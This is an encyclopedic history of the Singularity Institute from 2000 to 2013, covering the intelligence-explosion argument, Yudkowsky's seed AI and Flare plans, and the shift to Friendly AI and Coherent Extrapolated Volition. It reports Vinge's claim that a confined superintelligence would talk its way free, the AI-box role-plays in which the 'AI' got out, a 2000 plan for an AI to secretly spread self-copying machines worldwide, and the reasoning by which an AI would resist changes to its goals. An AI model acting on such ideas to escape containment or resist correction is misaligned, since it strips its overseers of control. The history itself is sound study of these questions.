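# The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, 2000 to 2013

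## The ideas and people behind the Institute before 2000

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that operated from July 2000 until January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founders wanted to build an artificial intelligence that would improve itself until it far surpassed humans. Within a few years its main thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had concluded that such a machine might well kill everyone, and the Institute turned from trying to build one to working out how anyone could make one safe. The Institute is worth studying mainly because AI safety researchers still use terms and arguments it developed or spread, and also because it is commonly said to have been the only organization working on the problem in those years.

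The founders did not invent their central idea. They took it from a British statistician who had published it when computers still filled rooms.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which would now usually be called a superintelligence. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell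 us how to keep it under control".

Good did not explain in 1965 how to meet that condition. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine soon, and Good valued the machine, half in jest, at a "megakeynes", a million times one economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. But Good added that the sign was uncertain, so the figure could as easily be a loss. Good (1959) was blunter in an earlier lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that the explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The Institute later used the term Friendly AI for a machine that has such an aim and stays good for humanity as it changes itself.

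Good also endorsed the theory of rational choice that the Institute would use for most of its later work. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. A rational agent, on this theory, weights each number by the probability of the outcome and picks the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth −200. Its expected utility is 9 − 20 = −11, so the agent rejects it if doing nothing is worth 0. The formula puts no limit on what U may reward. An agent pursues a badly chosen U as competently as a good one, which is why people who think about AI in these terms worry so much about the choice of U.

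Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the first machine existed is too strong. Each generation of designers gets cleverer, but the next improvement may also get harder to find, and the argument depends on which grows faster. Yudkowsky explained this well in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan years after the Institute had changed its name. If an improvement of size δ makes an AI clever enough to find a further improvement of size kδ, and so on, the total gain is δ(1 + k + k² + …). If k is one half, the sum never passes 2δ and the process fizzles out. If k stays at 1.1, the fiftieth follow-up improvement is more than a hundred times the size of the first.

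Nobody knew the value of k, and Yudkowsky granted that it depends on facts about algorithms that no one can settle by reasoning alone. He offered as some evidence that computer chess kept improving after programs passed the human level, and that human ancestors did not need exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees to become far more capable. I think both are good reasons to deny that human intelligence is a ceiling, but neither shows that an AI's gains would feed back on themselves with k above one, because neither chess programs nor human brains were improving themselves.

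I. J. Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess about the method, a very large artificial neural network that learns by positive and negative reinforcement, has proved much more accurate.

### Vinge and the word "Singularity"

The Institute took the word "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence would change the world so much that human concepts could no longer predict events, much as a dog cannot predict what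 its owner will do. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea, but thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress.

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first requires what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and reason across the full range of tasks people can do. The term "artificial general intelligence" entered the Institute's official statement of purpose only in 2007. Vinge suspected that the routes through human beings were much easier, because evolution had already solved their hardest problems.

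Vinge based his forecast mostly on the steady growth of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that some researchers believed single neurons compute far more than most people assume. If they were right, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the Singularity might never come. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of replies collected by the economist Robin Hanson, one contributor remarks that a "resistive term" removes any singularity, and that the real world always supplies such a term, in the form of glitches, power failures and angry neighbours.

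Vinge thought no one could stop or contain such a machine. A government that banned such machines would only give a rival the advantage. Confinement would fail too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have about 114 years in each hour of theirs to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour those.

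Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results and did not think it the most frightening. Philosophers call this kind of danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He also complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of the intelligence explosion, which is a little unfair given Good's 1959 lecture. But Vinge proposed no research programme to reduce the danger. He hoped that people could still choose the starting conditions, and he recommended more work on joining humans to computers.

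### The Extropians and Yudkowsky

Vinge's essay found eager readers among the transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. In the 1990s many of them met on email lists, especially that of the Extropians, a movement whose principles were written by the philosopher Max More. The web page *Extropianism* presents the movement as an answer to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who expected population to outrun food, and argues that the price of wheat had fallen for two hundred years while the population grew. Cases like this led easily to the view that technology solves the problems that frighten people, so it is better to have more of it sooner.

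Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in September 1979, attended neither high school nor college and taught himself from books. In a message called *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading a sentence about human history reaching a singularity on page 47 of a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*, agreeing with it, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, in November 1996, he published the essay "Staring Into The Singularity" on the web, aged seventeen. He announced it to the Extropians list in a note called *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which gave the essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

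The essay opened with arithmetic that Papworth (2005) copied onto a blog nine years later in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose each doubling takes two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves computer programs. Two years after these programs match humans, their speed doubles. They now do two years' work in one year, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. Papworth's copy put the date at 2021.

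This argument adds a timetable to Good's intelligence explosion. The timetable is the weak part, because it assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last and that thinking is the only bottleneck, when chip factories also take time to build. Yudkowsky himself dropped the timetable. In the later interview, he told Horgan that AI is a software problem and that nobody can time it by Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. By then he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had acquired so many incompatible meanings.

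By September 1998 he had admitted in a message that he got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. In 1996 he had felt sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive. He still believed that they would be ethical, but no longer that this would prevent them from "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. So he already accepted that the project might kill everyone, and he wanted to go ahead anyway. He wrote that his dedication hardly changed whether he put the chance of a bad end at 0% or at 90%. He argued that humanity would die out some day in any case, that some generation would have to choose between Singularity and extinction, and that there was no reason to put the choice off.

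The argument is bad because a later generation might make the same choice with far better preparation. But it contradicts the simple story that the Institute's founders began as cheerful optimists who had never thought of extinction. Yudkowsky had thought of extinction but had drawn no practical conclusion from it.

In 1999 he started a mailing list of his own for people who wanted to act. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, explained that the Extropians list, its parent, threw off sparks of "concentrated future shock" but had too little to say about what to do now, and that nobody talking there had the resources to do anything. This is one impatient member's view of the Extropians. The new Singularitarian list would bring enthusiasts together with researchers and, above all, with money. He joked that he would relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. The charter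 ruled out ethics and philosophy, except in passing, along with the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and sent such talk back to the Extropians. A group that had agreed on speed thus had no regular place on its own list to ask whether speed was wise. (The charter gives the launch date as Sunday, March 11, but that day was a Thursday. The announcement, sent on April 5, promised April 11, which was a Sunday.)

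*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to that end. One of the principles, "Globalism", required Singularitarians to be willing to share whatever fate the Singularity brought to everyone else, so a person who hoped to become a god alone did not qualify. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already proposed an institution to carry out the work. Yudkowsky also wrote technical designs in these years for a seed AI, an AI able to understand and rewrite its own design.

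### The founding, and a short chronology

Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) had read these writings. On July 27, 2000, they founded the Institute with Yudkowsky, who was twenty, and provided its initial funding.

They set it up as a 501(c)(3) charity, an American nonprofit that pays no federal income tax on its charitable income and whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Each year such a charity files a public Form 990 with the tax authority, showing what it received and spent, who ran it, what it paid them and its stated purpose.

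*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a referenced chronology on the Timelines wiki, reports that the Institute gave its purpose in its tax returns for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" is weak evidence of what the founders thought in July 2000, because a charity fills in its return after the year ends.

The dates below also come from Timelines, and serve as a guide to the rest of the history.

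- **July 27, 2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Institute.
- **June 15, 2001:** Yudkowsky publishes version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for a safe self-improving AI.
- **February 2, 2005:** The Institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area.
- **May 13, 2006:** The first Singularity Summit, the Institute's public conference, takes place at Stanford University.
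- **November to December 2008:** Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debate on Hanson's blog how sudden an intelligence explosion would be.
- **February 2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a community blog about rationality.
- **November 2009:** The Institute discovers a theft, which it reports as $118,803.
- **November 2011:** Luke Muehlhauser, an intern seven months earlier, becomes executive director.
- **May 11, 2012:** Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explains why GiveWell does not recommend it.
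- **December 6, 2012:** Singularity University, a separate organization, announces that it has acquired the Summit.
- **January 30, 2013:** The Institute announces its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

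## The plan to build a self-improving AI, 2000 to 2003

Timelines reproduces a passage from the Institute's website that gives the founding date as July 27, though at least one other early account gives July 22. The charity announced its tax-exempt status on April 8, 2001, and only then began to accept donations.

The founders meant the purpose on the Institute's tax returns literally, and expected the Institute to write the program itself. But when the tax exemption came through, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* described the Institute's current work as the analysis of seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, plus some early attempts to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. The programming had not begun, and the plan for getting to it had already changed once.

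### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on January 1, 2000, seven months before the Institute existed. He had worked backwards from a finished seed AI, asking what would have to exist just before it, then before that, until he reached something that a couple of programmers could start on immediately.

He wanted two lines of software, a new programming language called Flare and a basic AI called Aicore that other programmers could build on. Aicore's main parts would be "domdules", short for domain modules, each giving the AI a feel for one subject. A domdule would hold data structures that represent things in its subject and small routines that notice simple facts about them. It would also connect those facts to the AI's goals, so that the AI could understand what a design was for and eventually invent a new one. If a programmer wrote a domdule for cash flow,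 an AI that already knew how to look for anomalies would, after some experience, look for them in cash flow.

Source code was the most important subject. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex", which people lack, though they have a visual cortex. He compared human programmers to blind painters who work pixel by pixel.

The main steps ran as follows:

1. Flare Zero, a rough version of the language. Yudkowsky would explain the design and hand it to another programmer, and open-source volunteers would join once there was something to run.
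2. Aicore One, also known as Chrystalyn. Yudkowsky would design this himself, using the existing language Python if Flare was not ready. Volunteers, and later businesses, would write the domdules.
3. Flare One, the complete language, and then Flare Two, with Aicore built into it, so that the computer could spot a programmer's silly mistakes.
4. Aicore Two, with a "Planetary AI Pool" through which copies of the AI around the world would swap the tricks they had learned.
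5. A self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions. This one would understand programs well enough to rewrite any of them, including its own.
6. Aicore Three, whose domdules would learn to connect with one another without human help, and which would start to improve its own code.
7. Elisson, the seed AI proper, which a central research project would build out of the best version of Aicore.
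8. "Transcendence". The Institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer, perhaps for a few days and a couple of million dollars, and run Elisson on it.

Yudkowsky wanted to fund Flare first, even though Aicore was essential to the plan and Flare was not. Flare was easier to write and much easier to explain, and he thought an early success would bring volunteers and credibility.

In the middle stages of the plan, Yudkowsky expected thousands of companies to pay to improve the AI, much as companies had grown up around the free operating system Linux. He reasoned that an AI that made software cheaper to write would sell easily. The Institute would only have to fund the prototype, run the websites and keep a few people working full time. He guessed that it needed $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years with two programmers. The last stages might cost $100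 million to $1 billion. He hoped for a substantial number of users after four years and thought another six would be enough for the rest, though he called all his development times wild guesses. He was "extremely reluctant" to found the organization himself and asked readers to suggest someone with more talent for it.

In the last part of the plan, Elisson would take over leadership of the effort once it passed human intelligence. It would use a small laboratory in the Institute's basement (a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine) to develop, probably within a couple of days, machines that build things molecule by molecule. These machines would copy themselves around the world in secret until there were enough "tiny guardians" to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. People outside the project would hear about it only then. Yudkowsky expected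 that deaths, then about 150,000 a day, would stop.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted speed

The plan's target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky wanted to move quickly because he thought molecular machines, which the engineer Eric Drexler had popularized under the name nanotechnology, would arrive soon and that governments would turn them into weapons. He expected these weapons to destroy the world if it stayed on its existing course.

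He compared technologies by their "CRNS time", short for "current rate, no Singularity", which is the date a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no other technology on the list came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He believed that money and programmers could close the ten-year gap between nanotechnological weapons and AI, because AI was comparatively easy to accelerate, whereas no amount of effort would bring uploading forward by thirty years.

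The argument is better than it may look, but it depends on a comparison that Yudkowsky did not make. Let n be the chance that nanotechnological war kills everyone if AI comes late. Let s be the chance that a carefully built, late AI kills everyone, and f the chance that a hurried one does. If hurrying avoids the war altogether, it is the safer choice only when

f < n + (1 − n) × s

In a worked example, Yudkowsky used 30% for n, the chance of such a war. If s is 10%, hurrying is safer as long as f, the chance that a hurried AI kills everyone, is below 37%. Above that, it is better to slow down and risk the war. He argued for speed mainly by discussing n and said little about f. He wrote that humanity was in no position to be "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity it got, which would follow only if nearly every kind was survivable.

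The estimate of n was shaky too. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how the descent into war would go or what stages the technology would pass through. By the end of 2010, neither the molecular weapons nor the seed AI existed.

One of his fallbacks, in case nanotechnology came first, was to have an AI already designed for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. This AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more options. He considered this the most effective way to prepare, although it would mean running the least understood version of the AI at the most dangerous moment.

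The plan included some precautions. Aicore Two would have a simple, provisional goal system in case the pool of AIs took off unexpectedly, and Aicore Three would have almost all the precautions one would want in a real AI. But Yudkowsky worried at least as much about people who might interfere. His "nightmare scenario" was a Board of Directors that lost its nerve when the seed AI was ready, or demanded "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He wanted the engineers to decide the AI's goals, and proposed a safeguard for them. Because the code and the Institute's records would be open, staff who disagreed with the Board could take everything and start a new institute, but this would not have protected anyone from the engineers themselves.

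### The plan shrinks

On September 1, 2000, when the Institute was five weeks old, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete, according to Timelines. Some parts were obsolete only because they explained how to found the Institute, which now existed. The other changes were to the strategy, because Yudkowsky now thought that an AI industry might be unnecessary. The Institute no longer planned to develop the AI in the open, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky explained that he understood seed AI better than before, so the job might take fewer resources, and he kept the old plan as a fallback in case it did not.

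Yudkowsky (2001) was blunter the following January in a mailing-list message, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*. He wrote that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. Another correspondent, Samantha Atkins (not the co-founder Sabine Atkins), asked where he had written this up and where the plans for development, funding and staffing were.

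The January 2000 plan had many weak points, but its success could be judged by whether businesses used Aicore. It would also have paid for some of its own progress. The private version dropped the outside users, the volunteers and the engineers' right to leave with the code. It relied instead on a theory of how to build a mind, and would work only if that theory was sound.

### How the AI would think

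Yudkowsky had been writing up the theory since before the plan, and posted the first part of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in September 1998. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, described it as about half finished and gave it several alternative titles, including "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". A rewritten version followed in May 2000, which Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." It covered both general intelligence and the special problems of seed AI.

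The central claim was that a mind has many specialized parts and that somebody has to design them. Yudkowsky thought earlier AI researchers had gone wrong by looking for a few simple principles, sometimes combined with a great many facts, because the small computers of the 1950s and 1960s could run nothing else. He admired one exception, Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb and had produced new results in game-playing and chip design. Today's strongest AI systems count against his belief in hand-built complexity. They come mostly from fairly simple learning methods running at enormous scale, which is closer to Good's 1965 guess than to Yudkowsky's in 2000.

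The most developed version of the theory is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote as a chapter for an academic book and circulated as a draft in April 2002. It divides a mind into five levels, each of which depends on the one below it.

The lowest level is code, which does the job that neurons do in a brain. The next level is the sensory modalities, systems such as vision that pick out features and build images from them. An AI could have a modality for source code, previously called the codic cortex. Concepts, the third level, are reusable patterns that the mind abstracts from what it perceives through its modalities. A thought combines several concepts into a temporary structure, and deliberation strings thoughts together to explain, predict, plan or design.

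A person who hears the words "triangular light bulb" can imagine one without ever having seen it. The concept "light bulb" calls up an image, "triangular" changes the image, and the person can then wonder how such a bulb would fit in a box. On this account, a program that merely stores the symbol TRIANGULAR next to the symbol BULB has not had the thought, because it has no image for the concepts to act on. That was a reasonable criticism of much of the AI of the time, but knowing that a mind needs concepts does not tell a programmer how to write the part that forms them.

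### Why self-modification should compound

Yudkowsky also had to explain why a seed AI would take off and not just get slightly better. He began with evolution, which built human intelligence without foresight. Evolution can keep a change only if it helps at once, so it cannot make three useless changes to reach a valuable fourth, as a designer can. People cannot rewrite the parts of their brains that do the thinking, but an AI that reads its own source code as naturally as people see shapes could be its own designer.

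Good's feedback loop would then take over. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would improve especially fast near the human level. He reasoned that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so reaching human-level intelligence should sharply increase an AI's programming ability. He expected an AI to go quickly from much dumber than people to much smarter, with little chance of stopping in between.

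The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second half is much less so. An AI could certainly edit itself more easily than a person can. But as the previous section explained, self-improvement runs away only if each improvement leads to another at least as large, and easy access to one's own code does not guarantee that. No Neanderthal ever wrote a program, so the comparison with Neanderthals does not measure how much programming ability a given gain in intelligence adds.

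Yudkowsky recognized that the process might stall. He wondered whether the Planetary AI Pool would collect all the easy gains in its first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen. He thought even Aicore Three, which would work on its own code, was necessary but not sufficient, because a real take-off would also need a "fundamental spark of creativity". His theory therefore held that self-improvement stalls below some threshold and explodes above it. He did not say how to locate the threshold in advance, which would matter to anyone judging whether the program was safe to run.

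In practice the first targets were modest. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called for the parts of the AI to work in isolation, and then for all of them to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, in which the programmers had arranged every step beforehand. On his website, Yudkowsky writes that he no longer considers the theory in *Levels* useful for building an AI.

### Flare

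Flare was the only part of the January 2000 plan that the Institute tried to carry out more or less as written. When Yudkowsky published the plan, he had over half a megabyte of notes on the language but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" for advertising software that did not exist. On July 16, 2001, in a message headed *PROJ: Flare*, he told programmers that the project had still not started and pointed them to some quickly written notes. Eight days later, in *Fwd: flare announcement*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the project's formal launch. The Institute's Board had chosen the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin to lead it.

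The new idea in Flare was annotation. In the older language LISP, which AI researchers had long favoured, programs and data are both lists, so a program can read and change other programs, or itself. But the meaning of an item in a list often depends on its position. If a program stores a point as (3 5), meaning 3 across and 5 up, and someone inserts a colour at the front, other code will mistake the colour for the first coordinate. Flare would use XML, a format that stores information as labelled elements inside other elements. A point would have an element for "across" and another for "up", and a programmer could add one for "colour" without disturbing either. Programs would also be written in XML, so anyone could attach a note to any piece of code. Notes would sit in separate "planes", so that two programmers working independently could annotate the same object without overwriting each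 other's work.

The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) explained what this had to do with seed AI. One note attached to a function could contain its tests, and another could state a condition it must always satisfy, such as changing nothing outside itself. An AI could then alter the function, run it, catch any violation of the condition, and use the tests to measure whether the new version was better. The AI's programmers would not have to become experts on compilers first. This is a sensible way to organize automatic changes to code, but it does not explain how the AI would find good changes. The Institute acknowledged that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, "maybe ninety-seven hundredths", was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages.

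The choice of XML drew objections within days. Samantha Atkins thought it a poor basis for a language. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: PROJ: Flare* that by XML he meant a tree of elements to which one can attach information, and that the familiar text full of angle brackets would appear only when a program was saved or inspected. Another message in the thread, also titled *Re: PROJ: Flare*, objected that constantly translating between the form programmers write and the XML form would waste computing time, and asked what the interpreter would hold in memory. That would be up to whoever wrote the interpreter, and the Singularity Institute (2001) acknowledged in its overview of the language that no implementation existed yet.

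On the main page of Flare, its programming language project, the Singularity Institute (2001) said it hoped to start writing code in late August. The project's home page lists a team of five: Myshkin as manager, Yudkowsky for specifications and architecture, Mike Li as senior architect, and Michael Baj and Richard Walker as software engineers. In December the Institute acquired the address flare.org. In 2003 it officially cancelled the project without having produced a usable language.

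Flare is usually said to have ended because the Institute focused more on Friendly AI. The source for this is weak: *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article. But the explanation is plausible, since Yudkowsky's attention had moved toward Friendly AI since *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Flare was also easy to drop. The Institute had expected from the start that it might have to begin the AI in Python, with programmers imitating Flare's features by hand, and by 2003 there was no AI code that needed a better language.

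### The call for programmers

Three years after its founding, the Institute had published a theory of intelligence, a design for a friendly goal system and the specifications of a programming language. It had not built a seed AI, any version of Aicore, or a working Flare. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, a late 2002 appeal for funding, Yudkowsky named building a Singularity movement and developing Friendly AI theory as the steps on which he had made substantial progress. The AI project did not formally end, and in May 2004 the Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, still had an item headed "AI Project Update".

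On April 30, 2003, Yudkowsky posted an update to SL4, his mailing list on superintelligence and related subjects. Timelines reports that he wrote of the need for an executive director and for "extremely bright programmers". But in 2000 he had assumed that any competent and creative programmer could take over Flare, and that his existing ideas would be enough for the AI without another genius. By January 2001 he thought he could do it by himself. Now the project depended on a few very unusual people, whom the Institute did not have and did not know how to find.

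Yudkowsky decided to write a book on the theory and practice of human rationality, hoping it would attract the kind of programmers the Institute wanted to recruit. He did not write it that year, but the idea probably led to the long series of blog posts he began a few years later, which brought the Institute many readers.

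## The turn to Friendly AI theory, 2001 to 2008

While the programming stalled, Yudkowsky changed his mind about what the program would do once it ran. In January 2000 he had worried much more about nanotechnological weapons and timid boards of directors than about the AI. By May 2004 he thought that almost anyone who built a self-improving AI without first solving very hard theoretical problems would kill everyone on Earth. He wrote nearly all of the Institute's theory in these years, so its direction changed mostly because his opinion did.

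### The belief that a smart enough mind would be good

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky traced his early optimism to a "philosophical blunder" about morality that he made at sixteen. The blunder led him to think that he only needed to build a very powerful self-improving AI and "wave it cheerily on its way". He presumably reasoned that if some things really are right, a mind far better than ours at finding things out would discover what they are and then do them. The last step is weak, because a mind can know exactly what people mean by "right" and have no goal of doing what is right.

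Yudkowsky wrote that he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty, which puts the admission between September 1999 and September 2000, close to the Institute's founding. In the autumn of 2008 he described a slower change in a series of blog posts about his intellectual coming of age. These posts are recollections, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* Yudkowsky (2008) warned that he was not sure of the order of events, "let alone what year" they happened. On this account, he treated Friendly AI as a precaution in 2001, reasoning that if you did not know whether one design would be friendly, you should choose another that you knew would be. But he did not yet believe that a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into something as pointless as paperclips.

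Yudkowsky recalled that he changed his mind while trying to write a science fiction story about a physical device, with no mind, that forced a chosen outcome to happen. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the device was a third example of something that narrows the future down to a few of its possible states. He called anything that does this an optimization process. The idea mattered because people tend to imagine that an agent with a goal could think the goal over and reject it as silly, but nobody imagines this of a device. He now saw a superintelligence as an engine that would steer the future toward whatever its utility function specified. He concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled space with "computers without programs to run".

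Yudkowsky asked himself how he had missed this for six years, which puts the change in 2003. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* gives the same year. Someone who knew him then commented under the post that most of the change had happened about a year earlier.

Yudkowsky had accepted since 1998 that superintelligent beings might kill everyone, but he took comfort in the belief that they would have a good reason. He gave up that belief between 2000 and 2003.

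### *Creating Friendly AI*

Five weeks before the Institute announced its programming language Flare, it published a book-length design for the goals of a seed AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits people and does not harm them, whatever goes on inside it. He rejected safeguards that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since they would fail once it became smart enough. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. (He later supported this point with three role-plays in 2002 and 2005, now known as the AI-box experiments. Timelines reports that each ended with the "AI" going free.) Safety therefore had to come from the AI's goals. The short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* states, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

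Yudkowsky thought that trying to give an AI good goals by writing rules for it would fix the programmers' mistakes in place. He understood the appeal of an Asimov-style law that no AI may ever kill a human, because a rule without exceptions has no loopholes. To explain his objection, he imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road people should drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. An AI with the goal "keep traffic on the right" would go on doing it even if driving on the left saved lives, while an AI with the goal of preventing accidents would find out which side was safer.

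In 2004 Yudkowsky gave a second reason not to program an AI with a short list of moral rules. He supposed for the sake of argument that human values are a sum of 245 components. Ten commandments might at best give the AI rough copies of ten of them. The AI would then pursue those ten and ignore the other 235, so it might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Ten commandments sound sufficient to people only because people already have the other values.

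Yudkowsky's alternative was to make the AI treat its own goals as possibly mistaken. Ordinary goal systems already do this with lesser goals. If an AI wants to cure patients and learns that a drug harms them, it stops giving the drug without being forced to. But such a system gives the AI no way to learn that its highest goal is wrong. His remedy was a design feature called "external reference semantics". According to Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, an AI with this feature regards its current top goals as its best approximation to something outside itself, much as a scientist regards a theory, rather than as "correct by definition". It then treats what the programmers tell it about its goals as evidence about that thing.

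A small calculation shows why such an AI would welcome correction. Suppose an AI is 80% sure its programmers meant one goal and thinks there is a 20% chance they meant another. Acting on the likelier goal is worth 10 if the AI guessed correctly and −100 if it did not. The AI could instead ask first, which subtracts 1 from the result, and then act on the goal they meant.

Act now: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

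Ask first: 10 − 1 = 9

So an AI that is unsure which goal is correct asks. An AI that took the likelier goal as correct by definition would value acting at 10 and asking at 9, so it would never ask. It would also expect only losses from letting anyone change its goal.

With the same numbers, the AI stops asking once it is more than about 99.1% sure that it has understood, even if it is wrong. The method therefore relies on the AI's confidence being well founded, which depends on rules for weighing evidence that the programmers also have to get right.

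Yudkowsky also tried to guard against mistakes of this kind. The AI was to model the events that had led to its own creation and judge which of them were valid causes of its goals. If it found that it held a value only because a programmer had mistyped a line, it would discard the value. He hoped that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant, and would redesign itself if someone later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*. The Alignment Forum entry describes a further safeguard, a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to put off rapid self-improvement while they catch up.

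The design did not settle what the AI's goals should approximate. Yudkowsky offered a rough summary, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant it for human readers. The book's actual definition required the AI to work out which parts of human minds everyone shares and which vary from person to person, and to build an unselfish morality mostly from the shared part. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that an AI could apply this definition only once it was superintelligent. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, asked what would guide it until then. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not meddle in the real world, and that if it had to, it should do what its programmers told it.

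### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

In May 2004 Yudkowsky made his next attempt to say what the AI should aim at, which he first called "Collective Volition". He thought that choosing "something nice to do with the AI" was easier than designing a goal that would not accidentally wipe out the human species. He gave the example of an AI trained to make people smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He considered a third problem, keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, relatively straightforward in theory. This was too optimistic, and the Institute's researchers were still working on the problem a decade later.

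Yudkowsky's proposal starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but Yudkowsky wrote that in another sense Fred wants box B, and he called this second kind of wanting Fred's "volition". An AI that considered only people's decisions would be like a genie that grants wishes literally.

The AI would predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, disapproves of killing out of hatred, and would be horrified by the idea if he felt less hatred. It then leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, the AI would predict how people would develop together, through argument and company, since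 no one grows up in isolation.

The further the AI carries this process, the less its result may resemble what Fred now thinks. Yudkowsky named three quantities for it to track:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At a short distance he would agree at once, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
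- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself, as when Fred would want a banana only if he did not have one.

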